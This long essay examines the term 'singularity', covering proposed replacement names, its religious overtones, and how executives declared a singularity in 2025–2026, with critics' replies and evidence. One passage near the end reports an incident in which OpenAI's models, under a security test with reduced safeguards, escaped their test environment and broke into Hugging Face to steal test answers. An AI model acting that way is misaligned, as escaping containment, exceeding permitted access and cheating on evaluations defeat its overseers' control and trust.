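The "Long Industrial Revolution", which Farrell and Shalizi used in 2026, is the recent name that best suits the historical sense. It covers two centuries of change from several causes, and people already know what an industrial revolution is. But it implies that AI is the latest stage of a familiar process, so it will not satisfy anyone who expects a break with the past. It also does not indicate whether people can predict what is coming.

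### How the names compare

The table judges each name by what it would suggest to someone who had not read a definition.

| Name | Conveys acceleration | Conveys unpredictability | Avoids infinity | Avoids religion | Applies to causes other than AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Only to those who know the mathematics | Partly | No | Disputed | Rarely, in current use |
| Whitewater world | No, only speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
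| The Spike | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The transcendence | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Concept Horizon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blind corner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technological phase change | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tipping point | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Emergence | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compressed 21st century | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not as Amodei defines it |
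| Technological adolescence | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long Industrial Revolution | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Avoiding infinity is easy, and only "the transcendence" has an obvious problem with religion. But no name clearly conveys both acceleration and unpredictability, the criteria in the first two columns. The names that convey acceleration, "the Spike" and "compressed 21st century", rely on a graph or a calendar, on which the future looks like a continuation of the past. Most names that convey unpredictability come from landscapes, where something blocks the view but nothing speeds up. Templeton noticed this problem with his own suggestion, the blind corner, but could not solve it.

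"Singularity" does not convey both ideas to most people either, so this probably isn't the main reason the replacements failed. A more important reason is that the old word had far more support: Kurzweil's bestseller, an annual conference and Singularity University. Most of the alternatives had one advocate and sometimes one blog post. "Singularity" also had few other uses in everyday speech, whereas "tipping point", "emergence" and "white water" already had other meanings, so a writer who adopted one would have had to explain the new sense.

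Researchers who wanted to discuss AI had the strongest reasons to abandon "singularity", but they could use "intelligence explosion" or "transformative AI" and had little need for a term that also covered earlier technologies such as the steam engine. That left few people looking for a name for the historical sense, and they disagreed about what they were naming. "Tipping point" refers to a moment, so it would not satisfy someone who dislikes "singularity" because it suggests a single point. "Adolescence" refers to a stage of life, and Vaill's "white water" refers to a condition that never ends.

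The writer who made the 2023 appeal has not settled on a replacement either. Writing about AI and American politics in October 2024, he called the period ahead "the chaos times" and said that people had called it the technological singularity "in the old days".

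## Whether the religious overtones come from the word or the idea

"Singularity" has no religious meaning in mathematics or physics. In mathematics, for example, it can mean a point where a function is undefined, as 1/x is at zero. The word "transcendence" may itself make people think of heaven, but the religious overtones of "singularity" must have come from what people used the word to describe. A new name would avoid these overtones if they have only become attached to the word, but it would acquire them too if the idea keeps producing them.

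### The rapture of the nerds

Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, the moment when Christ will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. People usually credit the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod with comparing the singularity to it. A character in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* mocks the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", and Shalizi (1999) used the phrase in the title of an enthusiastic review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*.

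In an interview, Velcro City Tourist Board's *Science fiction and politics* (2007), MacLeod says that "the Rapture for nerds" was his variation on "rapture of the nerds", which an Extropian had coined in a self-satirical article. He does not name the article or its author. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, reports a similar joke among the Extropians, who called the strange future they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture".

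Later satirists were not hostile outsiders either. In 2012 the science-fiction writers Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel whose technophobic hero serves on a jury that decides which inventions to release. In an online conversation with readers, also titled *The Rapture of the Nerds* (Doctorow and Stross, 2012), Doctorow said the book reflected "measured ambivalence", not contempt. Stross said he would find it "kind of cool" if everyone uploaded themselves to "AI heaven" tomorrow.

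One of the joke's three targets is the date. Kurzweil announced a year for the singularity, 2045, as preachers have often done for the end of the world. The Facebook group Singularity 2045 treated that year as a deadline and asked its members to send messages to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier.

Another target of criticism is the idea of sudden salvation. In *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, Sullivan (2005) uses "Technorapture" for the most extreme version of the singularity, in which intelligence or technology shoots up within hours and everyone on Earth uploads at once, perhaps disappearing from the physical universe. Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* includes such a disappearance, though Sullivan notes that it was a plot device.

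The third is immortality by uploading, or copying a mind into a computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* uses this hope to explain another nickname, "the rapture of the geeks". A person whose consciousness could move from one mechanical body to the next would never have to die.

Vinge's definition requires none of these. If machines slowly became more intelligent than people over several decades, and everyone still died at the usual age, Vinge could still call it a singularity. The joke is about one version of the idea, but it makes the others easy to dismiss too. But MacLeod himself said he had no objection in principle to the singularity, which happens in his novel, and Sullivan points out that the nerds in the book turn out to be right.

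### Evidence that the idea is responsible

People attached similar hopes to technology long before they had heard of a singularity, as the science-fiction writer David Brin pointed out in 1998 in his comment for Hanson's symposium on Vinge. For most of history, he wrote, people had hoped to reach a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. More recently, some had looked for it in knowledge and skill, a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism". Marxists and Freudians thought that applying their models of society or the mind would make people happier, and eugenicists hoped to improve the human animal. In the 1950s, enthusiasts for nuclear power promised energy too cheap to meter, and later generations felt the same passion for space colonies and then encryption.

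Brin's list is good evidence that people do not need the word "singularity" to have such hopes. But the list is loose, since it includes cheap electricity, which is far from salvation, and he gives no way to tell a transcendental dream from ordinary optimism. Despite this history, he thought a singularity highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity. Wanting to avoid disaster is not a reason to expect a singularity, and his history should make readers suspicious of this kind of thinking.

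Sandberg's warning about the "Transcension", which Broderick quoted in the same symposium, allows a more direct comparison because the word stays the same while the idea changes. People used "singularity" for the Transcension, in which people become more than human, but also for a point where progress starts to slow and for a prediction horizon. Sandberg worried most about the Transcension. It let people end a discussion by saying that nobody could know what came next, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. It also made many people feel helpless, because they saw it as all-powerful. If one of the three ideas attracts most of the religious feeling, the word they share is probably not the cause. This was only Sandberg's impression, though it came from discussions he knew well.

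Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, made the best-known scholarly case in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He compares ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with the writings of technologists such as Kurzweil, Moravec, the roboticist Kevin Warwick and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. "Apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "revelation". AP News' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) explains that the ancient texts encouraged people suffering hardship or persecution.

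Geraci looks in books on AI for three features that the biblical scholar Wayne Meeks identified in apocalyptic writing. Apocalyptic writers divide the world into good and bad, ask readers to interpret signs that the end is near, and claim to reveal hidden knowledge. In the AI books, the bad world is that of the ignorant, ageing body, and the good one is a world of machines where knowledge has no limit. Geraci also finds the same promise in these books as in the ancient texts. In the ancient texts, God gives the faithful a new world and glorious new bodies to live in it. In the AI books, people upload their minds, and a law of nature guarantees the result instead of God. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns would be an example.

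Several of these writers had their own names for what they expected, such as Moravec's "Mind Fire" and de Garis's "Artilect War". In Moravec's 1999 book *Robot*, as Williams describes it, vast minds turn the universe into a computer and are occasionally interested enough in the human past to replay all of it in full detail. This resembles a resurrection of the dead whether or not it is called a "singularity".

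Geraci's comparison works better for some features than for others. Any forecaster looks for signs, and any scientist prefers knowledge to ignorance, so those similarities show very little. The promise of a new body and an escape from death is much more specific, but Geraci chose authors who make that promise. He would have found little of it in Nordhaus's study of capital's share of income, so his case covers only the most ambitious forms of what people have called a singularity.

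The historian David Noble looked further back, tracing the religious hopes behind technology to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Joachim taught that the third age, one of pure spiritual knowledge, was close. According to Noble, some later craftsmen worked at their skills to bring that age nearer rather than to make life more comfortable. If so, people expected technology to help complete history centuries before anyone had a scientific name for the event.

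In a magazine column, *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, Doctorow (2007) offers a more general explanation. He argues that people who think the world is getting worse must eventually imagine it running out of ways to get worse, which is an apocalypse. People who believe in progress eventually run out of improvements to imagine, and the singularity is their equivalent. This explains why an endpoint attracts religious language, but people can believe in progress without imagining an endpoint, simply by expecting each generation to live a little better than the last. Doctorow also presents uploading as Vinge's definition of the singularity, although Vinge had defined it by superhuman intelligence.

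Stross put the religious explanation more harshly a few years after the novel, in *dude you broke the future* (2018). He calls transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" and says its mostly atheist followers cannot quite escape their own civilisation's history. He suggests looking for the places in the story where "a miracle happens". This is more useful than listing similarities to religion, because each miracle is a missing step, such as how to copy a living brain, that researchers can try to supply. Naam made a similar complaint about magical reasoning.

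### Evidence that wording matters

Max More himself hoped that people could go beyond their limits. He had given up on psychic phenomena and traditional religion when he was young, and concluded that only science and technology could make this possible. But in his 2002 dialogue with Kurzweil, he warned that people who wanted sudden salvation could easily hijack the concept of the singularity. He called them "Passive Singularitarians" because they would treat the future as other people's responsibility.

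According to More, this was already happening. He saw a distressing number of advocates of longer lives who did not seem to exercise or eat well, and who hoped that medicine would cure ageing before they died. Williams mentions a couple who intended to eat all the red meat they wanted, because they would be more surprised if science had not made ageing irrelevant within 25 years. That was in 1999, and science has still not done so. MacLeod knew a joke that Extropians do not change light bulbs, because they sit in the dark and wait for the technology to improve.

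More believed that describing the singularity as a specific point in time made passivity more likely, and that presenting it as the inevitable result of other people's work was worse. He also disliked Vinge's suggestion that all the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye", which he thought came close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture". Vinge's phrase recalls First Corinthians, in which Paul says that the dead will rise "in the twinkling of an eye".

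More's argument is plausible. Someone who believes both the date and the outcome are certain has nothing to do but wait, whereas the surge More expected would take hard work and might fail. But he criticises the wording of the forecast, not the name. He went on using "singularity" himself, and a forecaster could just as easily promise superintelligence on a fixed date and call it inevitable.

Some enthusiasts denied that they were passive. In December 1996 a contributor to the Extropians' mailing list replied to critics in a message headed *Re: Singularity-worship*. The writer conceded that the idea might look like "religious ecstasy" to others, but wanted to create minds better than human ones as soon as possible and could not see how this led to inactivity. The reply is only partly convincing, because the writer also said that those minds would "handle everything else" and that nobody needed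 to think about what happened afterwards, which would leave the most important decisions to the machines, however hard people worked to build them.

Religion does not always encourage waiting, either. A reader of Doctorow's column compared the singularity to *tikkun olam*, the Jewish idea of repairing the world, which the reader understood as a duty to bring about the messianic age through human effort. The passivity that worried More comes from the belief that salvation will arrive from outside, at a time people don't control.

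Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity and warned that technology could go badly wrong, but he did not accept that the desire for salvation was irrational. He suggested that people might have it precisely in order to anticipate the singularity, in which case irrational belief systems had hijacked the singularity and not the other way round. He did not explain how a future event could have given people an instinct in the past. People dreamed of flying long before there were aeroplanes, but that does not mean they were anticipating aeroplanes. It is simpler to suppose that people want to escape death and look for a way in whatever religion or technology they have.

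In the same reply, Kurzweil said that halting technological progress was "essentially impossible". He compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. So although he rejected passivity, he still described progress as inevitable, a view that More thought would encourage people to be passive.

### Whether the likeness makes the forecast false

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan wrote that the singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and an escape from real problems. Kurzweil answers this kind of criticism by saying that his predictions come from data on computing. Broderick gave a similar answer in the comments under Doctorow's column. He was tired of the joke about the Rapture, which he said he had answered ten years earlier, and insisted that the singularity was a metaphor from an exponential graph. He admitted that everything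 beyond the graph was guesswork, mixed with "desperate hope and deep, archaic dreads".

Kurzweil and Broderick are right about the logic. If astronomers announced that an asteroid would hit the Earth, their forecast would resemble the Book of Revelation, in which a burning star falls from the sky. The resemblance would not make the forecast wrong, and people would still test it by checking the calculations.

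The likeness to religion can still be a sign of wishful thinking among the forecasters. People tend to accept weaker evidence for a conclusion they badly want, and many people badly want to avoid death. A reader in the online discussion with Doctorow and Stross quoted Kevin Kelly's remark that people who predict a utopian future always expect it before their own deaths. More's best guess was around the middle of the century, when he would be in his eighties or nineties, and he said he hoped he was being too pessimistic. Schmidhuber admitted to much the same wish. This is a good reason to give little weight to how many people believe the forecasts or how strongly they believe them. It does not count against Roodman's population figures or Nordhaus's productivity data, which anyone can check whether or not they share the hope.

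Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told AP News that the scientific case for transhumanist theories like Kurzweil's was "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife". Yet he takes the risks of powerful AI seriously enough to have helped organise a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. A person can therefore expect very capable machines without believing that they will bring salvation.

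### Religious language under other names

Vinge and Broderick attributed the resemblance to religion partly to the calendar. In an afterword to *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious interest in transcendental events should coincide with real evidence of a singularity. In 2007 MacLeod called the idea's popularity a sophisticated form of millenarianism, the recurring belief that some superhuman power is about to transform life on Earth. He thought the idea had flourished between the fall of the Berlin Wall and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that its time had passed.

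Geraci thinks the religious language has spread, whereas it should have faded if the calendar or the dot-com boom had been responsible. He told AP News in August 2025 that the language had changed little since he first noticed it in the early 2000s, but that "what was once very weird is kind of everywhere".

Much of this language now appears without the word "singularity". According to AP News, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls the technology "godlike", and Altman has described OpenAI's technology as a "magic intelligence in the sky". The investor Peter Thiel has argued that AI could help bring about the Antichrist. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that people who talk about building "one true AI" seem to think they are creating God. Tegmark criticises some companies for a "pseudoreligious pursuit" of an alternative God. When the reporter asked Kurzweil whether AI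 was his religion, he eventually said yes.

Amodei's case is a better test, because he deliberately used the term "powerful AI" and avoided talk of salvation. AP News still quotes his hopes for the defeat of most diseases and a renaissance of democracy just after describing theorists who expect "a kind of technological apocalypse" and a new age of human evolution. His wording did not prevent the comparison, because a promise to end most disease sounds religious whatever the technology is called.

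"AGI", the usual abbreviation of "artificial general intelligence", has religious overtones too. The same report treats it as one of the names for the event that others call the singularity, and Geraci points out that Altman has a financial incentive to say that it is "right around the corner". Imminent arrival is one of the features the old joke mocked. Geraci says the fantasy made little money twenty years ago. Commercial interest therefore helps to explain why the language has spread, whichever term people use.

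"Superintelligence" has religious uses too. The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the Turing Church, a transhumanist religious movement, and found the belief that superintelligent beings might be running our world as a simulation. She compares this belief with Gnosticism, an ancient belief in a higher reality behind the physical world. Singler also collected tweets by people who said they were "blessed by the algorithm". Some were clearly joking and others perhaps not, but if a word as dry as "algorithm" can take on religious meaning, any technical term could.

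These examples make it hard to blame the word "singularity" for the religious language around AI, but they cannot show whether the word makes it worse. A reporter writing about religious language will choose quotations that contain it, and some come from critics who use "God" as an accusation. Shulman's experiments on jargon do not settle the question, because they measured how hard a text was to process. A direct test would give randomly chosen groups the same description of future machines under different names, and ask how believable and how religious it seemed. A second version could keep the name the same and vary only whether the text promised a fixed date or an escape from death. If More is right, those promises should also affect whether readers think their own actions matter.

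A new name could help more with the historical sense of "singularity". Von Neumann's idea, as Ulam reported it, includes no uploading, no immortality and no date. It does have some religious echoes, since Ulam wrote that human affairs as people knew them could not continue. But most of the overtones come from sharing a word with a more ambitious idea, and a separate name would remove that connection. The overtones are weakest when the singularity lies in the past, because people don't expect a past event to save them. Shalizi, for example, says the singularity was over by the end of 1918.

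## Whether a period of change can be named while it is happening

Historians usually name a period long after it ends, and some names make sense only in retrospect. Nobody in 1100 could have called their time the Middle Ages, because the name depends on what came later. But people do sometimes name their own time. In 1784 Immanuel Kant wrote that he lived in an age of enlightenment, though not in an enlightened age, and newspapers were writing about the Atomic Age within days of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

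"Industrial revolution" is a closer precedent than "Atomic Age" for the singularity that technology executives declared in 2026. The Atomic Age began with an explosion on a known date, while the executives were describing a more gradual change with no agreed beginning.

### How the Industrial Revolution got its name

The phrase "industrial revolution" came from French and was modeled on the political revolution of 1789. The earliest known example is a letter of July 1799 in which the diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto reported that an industrial revolution had begun in France. French writers used the phrase more often in the 1820s, usually for machines taking over a particular trade. In 1837 the economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui applied it to the transformation of England as a whole, which he traced to James Watt's steam engine and Richard Arkwright's spinning machines.

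Friedrich Engels used the German term for "industrial revolution" in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), writing that it had changed the whole of society and that people were only beginning to recognise its importance. No English translation appeared until 1887. John Stuart Mill wrote of "a sort of industrial revolution" in 1848, but he meant the effect that foreign trade can have on an undeveloped country.

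The name "Industrial Revolution" became standard in English only after the economic historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on the subject at Oxford in 1881 and 1882. His *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution in England* came out in 1884, the year after he died. He put the start of the period at about 1760, so English speakers took more than 120 years to settle on a name for it.

People at the time, such as Blanqui and Engels, could tell that something large was happening, but they and their successors were less reliable about what it was. Toynbee thought its essence was that competition had replaced medieval regulation of trade, whereas most people now think first of machines. DeLong puts the decisive acceleration in 1870, a generation after Blanqui's book. "Revolution" is also an odd word for a change that took several lifetimes. The economic historian Rondo Cameron called the name a misnomer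 in 1982, but this had no visible effect on its use. The name "Industrial Revolution" has probably lasted partly because people can use it while disagreeing about the dates, causes and speed of the change.

### The Anthropocene vote

Geologists recently had to decide whether to name a period that is still going on. In 2000 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed that human activity had ended the Holocene, the epoch that began about 11,700 years ago, and started a new one, the Anthropocene. They suggested that it began in the late eighteenth century.

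Geologists normally fix the start of a formal epoch at one spot in one layer of rock or sediment, using a marker that appears around the world at the same time. After more than a decade of work, a group of specialists proposed that the Anthropocene began in 1952, marked by plutonium from hydrogen-bomb tests in the mud of Crawford Lake, Ontario. In March 2024 the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, and its parent body upheld the result.

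Few opponents of a formal Anthropocene epoch doubted that people had changed the planet. Many objected that a start date of 1952 would leave out farming and the Industrial Revolution, and some preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", which can begin at different times in different places. The International Union of Geological Sciences expected scientists and the public to keep using the word informally.

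The need for an exact date harmed the proposal considerably. No committee has similar authority over the term "singularity", so anyone can announce a date for the singularity, as one company did in 2026.

### What the executives said

The recent declarations began with "The Gentle Singularity", an essay that OpenAI's Sam Altman published on his blog in June 2025. In it he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*). Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. But as Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*, Altman described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and said it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help.

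Altman also described progress as one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Such a curve has no event horizon. Another problem with the metaphor is that someone who crosses a black hole's event horizon has not yet reached the singularity.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, said on a podcast in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it "a point of no return" (LaPresse, 2026). LaPresse's account of what he meant includes AI that surpasses human intelligence and an era of extraordinary abundance. A few weeks later, he responded to a social network for AI agents by writing of "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). On 22 July he posted that "we are in the Singularity", and soon afterwards he gave the reason that AI was "already superhuman at many things", as quoted in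 Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more careful. He ended Google's developer conference on 19 May with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity". *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company had debated the line beforehand. Hassabis thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive in four years or sooner and that today's agents are a "practice run" for it, in the words of the headline of Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). At Stanford he said that in ten years people would realise that the present had been the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He was predicting how people would later describe the period, which is a safer claim than saying that it has begun.

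Altman went further in a podcast released on 25 July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch without taking it seriously, and he did not think any single event marked the tipping point. Vice's *What Is ‘The Singularity’ and Should You Be Afraid?* reports that in a later interview, in which he also called for limits on AI, he put humanity on the "eve of the singularity". Taken literally, his descriptions place the present first past the horizon, then inside the singularity, and then just before it.

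In a letter to investors dated 19 August, the payments company Stripe (2026) wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and that it had operated on that basis since. Stripe called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, and distanced itself from the "millenarian forecasts" that often accompany it. It said it had simply seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people were starting companies.

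In October Jack Clark of Anthropic told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "the singularity is here". He said that convincing evidence had appeared during the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He based his claim on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these allow better AI.

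| Date | Speaker | Claim | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | Past the event horizon, with superintelligence close | AI |
| January 2026 | Musk | Entered, with no way back | AI |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | In the foothills, with AGI perhaps four years away | AI, not yet reached |
| July 2026 | Musk | In it, with AI superhuman at many things | AI |
| July 2026 | Altman | In it, with no single defining moment | AI |
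| August 2026 | Stripe | Began on 1 January, when long-run trends changed | Historical |
| October 2026 | Clark | Began this year, as AI speeds up science | Mostly historical |

Stripe's letter comes closest to von Neumann's idea because it describes both acceleration and a world that "is becoming harder to predict", without mentioning superhuman minds. Clark's version also depends on the pace of change, although AI drives it. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, says that Clark quoted Vinge as defining the singularity by scientific progress too fast for people to keep up with. Vinge expected such progress, but he defined the singularity by the superhuman intelligence that would cause it. Clark therefore credited Vinge with a meaning closer to von Neumann's, as a science-fiction character did in 1989.

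### A break or a boom at Stripe

Stripe handles payments worth almost 2 per cent of world output, so it has data on a good deal of the economy. Its net revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41 per cent higher than a year earlier. According to Kahn, new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent, the largest jump in the company's history, and the number of businesses incorporating through its Atlas service more than doubled. The typical business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the typical 2025 newcomer had at the same stage.

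These are large changes, but the overall growth rate is less unusual than it looks, because Stripe was already growing fast. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the value of payments through Stripe rose by 38 per cent in 2024 and 34 per cent in 2025. Revenue and payment volume are different measures, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, growth of 41 per cent implies doubling every two years, which is only somewhat faster than the two years and four months implied by growth of 34 per cent.

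Stripe also acknowledges that its customers are not typical, because innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. Its customers include 88 per cent of the *Forbes* list of 50 leading AI companies, and the share of its revenue from AI and cryptocurrency firms is more than doubling each year. Atlas now handles over a quarter of all incorporations in Delaware, so some of its growth may have come from drawing customers away from rival services rather than from an increase in the number of people starting companies.

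Government data give a better idea of what happened elsewhere. Kahn cites an analysis of US Census figures in which the number of one-person firms rose by 20 per cent after 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. This fits the idea that AI agents let people run a business without employees. But US business applications also rose by about a quarter in 2020, during the pandemic, and people did not describe that increase as a singularity.

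Eight months of figures cannot show that a long-run trend has changed, because a temporary boom and a lasting change look alike at the start, though they should differ once investment falls. CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion between the end of September and the end of November, almost a fifth below its plan, and that the Nasdaq share index had its worst November since 2008. If Stripe's customers keep starting companies at the new rate through a long downturn, Stripe's claim will be much stronger. A collapse in share prices alone would not refute it, since British railway shares crashed in the 1840s and the railways still changed the country.

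### The replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has said what "singularity" means. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tries several definitions and finds that the present meets none of them. People have not merged with machines. There is no age of abundance, and some companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again. People can still switch the systems off, and in his view they can still see some way into the future. To test whether Good's ultraintelligent machine has arrived, Marcus lists ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and counts at most two that current systems can manage.

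Marcus is right about the missing definitions, though Stripe and Clark have since partly supplied them. His count of two of the ten tasks may be outdated. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* lists Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries among the tasks. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but AI has since settled some of its most famous problems.

Shivam collects other researchers' comments to *Business Insider*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did not think that Altman believed his own claim. Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which is hard to square with a belief that self-improving machines are already here. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".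 This is true in the AI sense, but self-reinforcing rapid progress is half of the definition in the historical sense, so his reply does not count against Stripe's claim.

Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compared the present to falling into a black hole. A person who crosses the event horizon is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet "everything still seems the same as before". Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning from their work, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

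The comparison is better than most borrowings from physics, because the exact position of an event horizon depends on everything that happens later, and no instrument carried by the falling person can detect it. If the start of a singularity is like that, people can date it only afterwards. Altman could not have known in June 2025 that humanity had crossed the horizon, nor could Marcus know that it had not. However, the comparison applies only to a point of no return. The definitions mostly refer to growth rates and the abilities of machines, which people can measure at the time.

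The neuroscientist Anil Seth also thinks that people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat from anywhere on an exponential curve, so feeling that we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are. Altman's essay had described the same illusion. Seth's argument is a reason to check whether doubling times are getting shorter rather than rely on impressions.

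James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, was the only one of these commentators to agree with Altman. He cited an incident that OpenAI had disclosed days before the podcast. During a security test with some safeguards reduced, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. They took about 17,600 actions over several days. Barrat took this to mean that AI had "slipped from our control".

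Other experts read the incident differently. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that a real singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed incompetent security. The break-in was serious, and it shows that a machine can be persistent and resourceful in ways its makers did not intend. But neither sense of "singularity" is about loss of control, which can happen without superintelligence and need not follow from it.

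### The evidence of acceleration

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI is now adding to knowledge. In July Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model; the papers addressed more than 370 open problems. In November a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, calls that proof a "taste of the singularity" and says such results are quickly becoming unremarkable.

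Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through OpenAI's proofs, and some are asking whether there is any point in continuing to work. Pure mathematics may already meet the definition Clark used at the IMF, which was progress too fast for people to keep up with. But the field is unusual because proofs don't require laboratories, patients or building permits.

AI research matters more for the feedback loop. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures AI agents by the longest task they can complete at least half the time, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need. That length rose from about four minutes for a Claude model released in March 2024 to about twelve hours by early 2026. It doubled seven and a half times in about 23 months, or once every three months. METR had earlier found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.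 Starting from the Claude model exaggerates the change, because GPT-4 had done about as well a year earlier. Counting from GPT-4, the doubling time is nearly five months, still shorter than seven. A shrinking doubling time points to hyperbolic growth, but this series is too short to show that it will keep shrinking.

The intervals between new models show why extrapolating such series is risky. According to figures Shivam cites, Anthropic took 444 days to replace one top model, 186 to replace the next and 73 to replace the one after that. Each gap was about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If that had continued, the remaining gaps would have added up to 49 days, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models by the end of March 2026. Instead, the interval levelled off at about 60 days.

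Anthropic has also published figures on its own work. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code in the company's products. On a test of speeding up model-training code, its Mythos Preview model averaged a 52-fold improvement, compared with about fourfold for a skilled person. On an open-ended research problem in AI safety, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of a performance gap in about a week, and Claude agents closed 97 per cent. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic says that models still have much worse judgement in choosing their own goals. It concludes that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

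Crowcroft argues against a singularity because using tools to make better tools "is as old as the flint and iron age". This is a fair argument against a singularity in the AI sense. But a singularity in the historical sense would also be driven by tools that make better tools, so the question is whether that cycle has become much faster.

There is little sign of acceleration in the wider economy, with world output still growing at around 3 per cent a year. Even the forecasts are modest compared with terms like "singularity". Clark presented an extreme scenario in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, an increase of 43 per cent, or about 9 per cent a year over four years. Real growth would be lower if these figures include inflation. Growth of 9 per cent a year would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is less than a third of Davidson's threshold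 for explosive growth.

Slow growth does not rule out the early stage of a period of accelerating change. John Stuart Mill was still unimpressed by the effects of machinery in 1871, after a century of steam engines.

### Which tests are met

The two senses need different tests, and a speaker who meets one has not met the others.

| Sense | Test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Technology is speeding up its own development | Met in AI research, at least in part |
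| Historical | Growth is accelerating across the economy | Not met |
| Historical | Informed people can no longer forecast the near future | Not shown |
| AI | Machines surpass the best people at some intellectual work | Met, but too weak to be enough |
| AI | Machines surpass people at every intellectual activity | Not met |
| AI | AI systems improve their successors without human direction | Not met |

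Musk based his July claim on AI being superhuman at many things, but this meets only the weakest standard. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1970s. The claim requires something much closer to Good's machine, and there is no agreed way to recognise one. At the end of November OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, but Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that it named no figure, deadline or referee.

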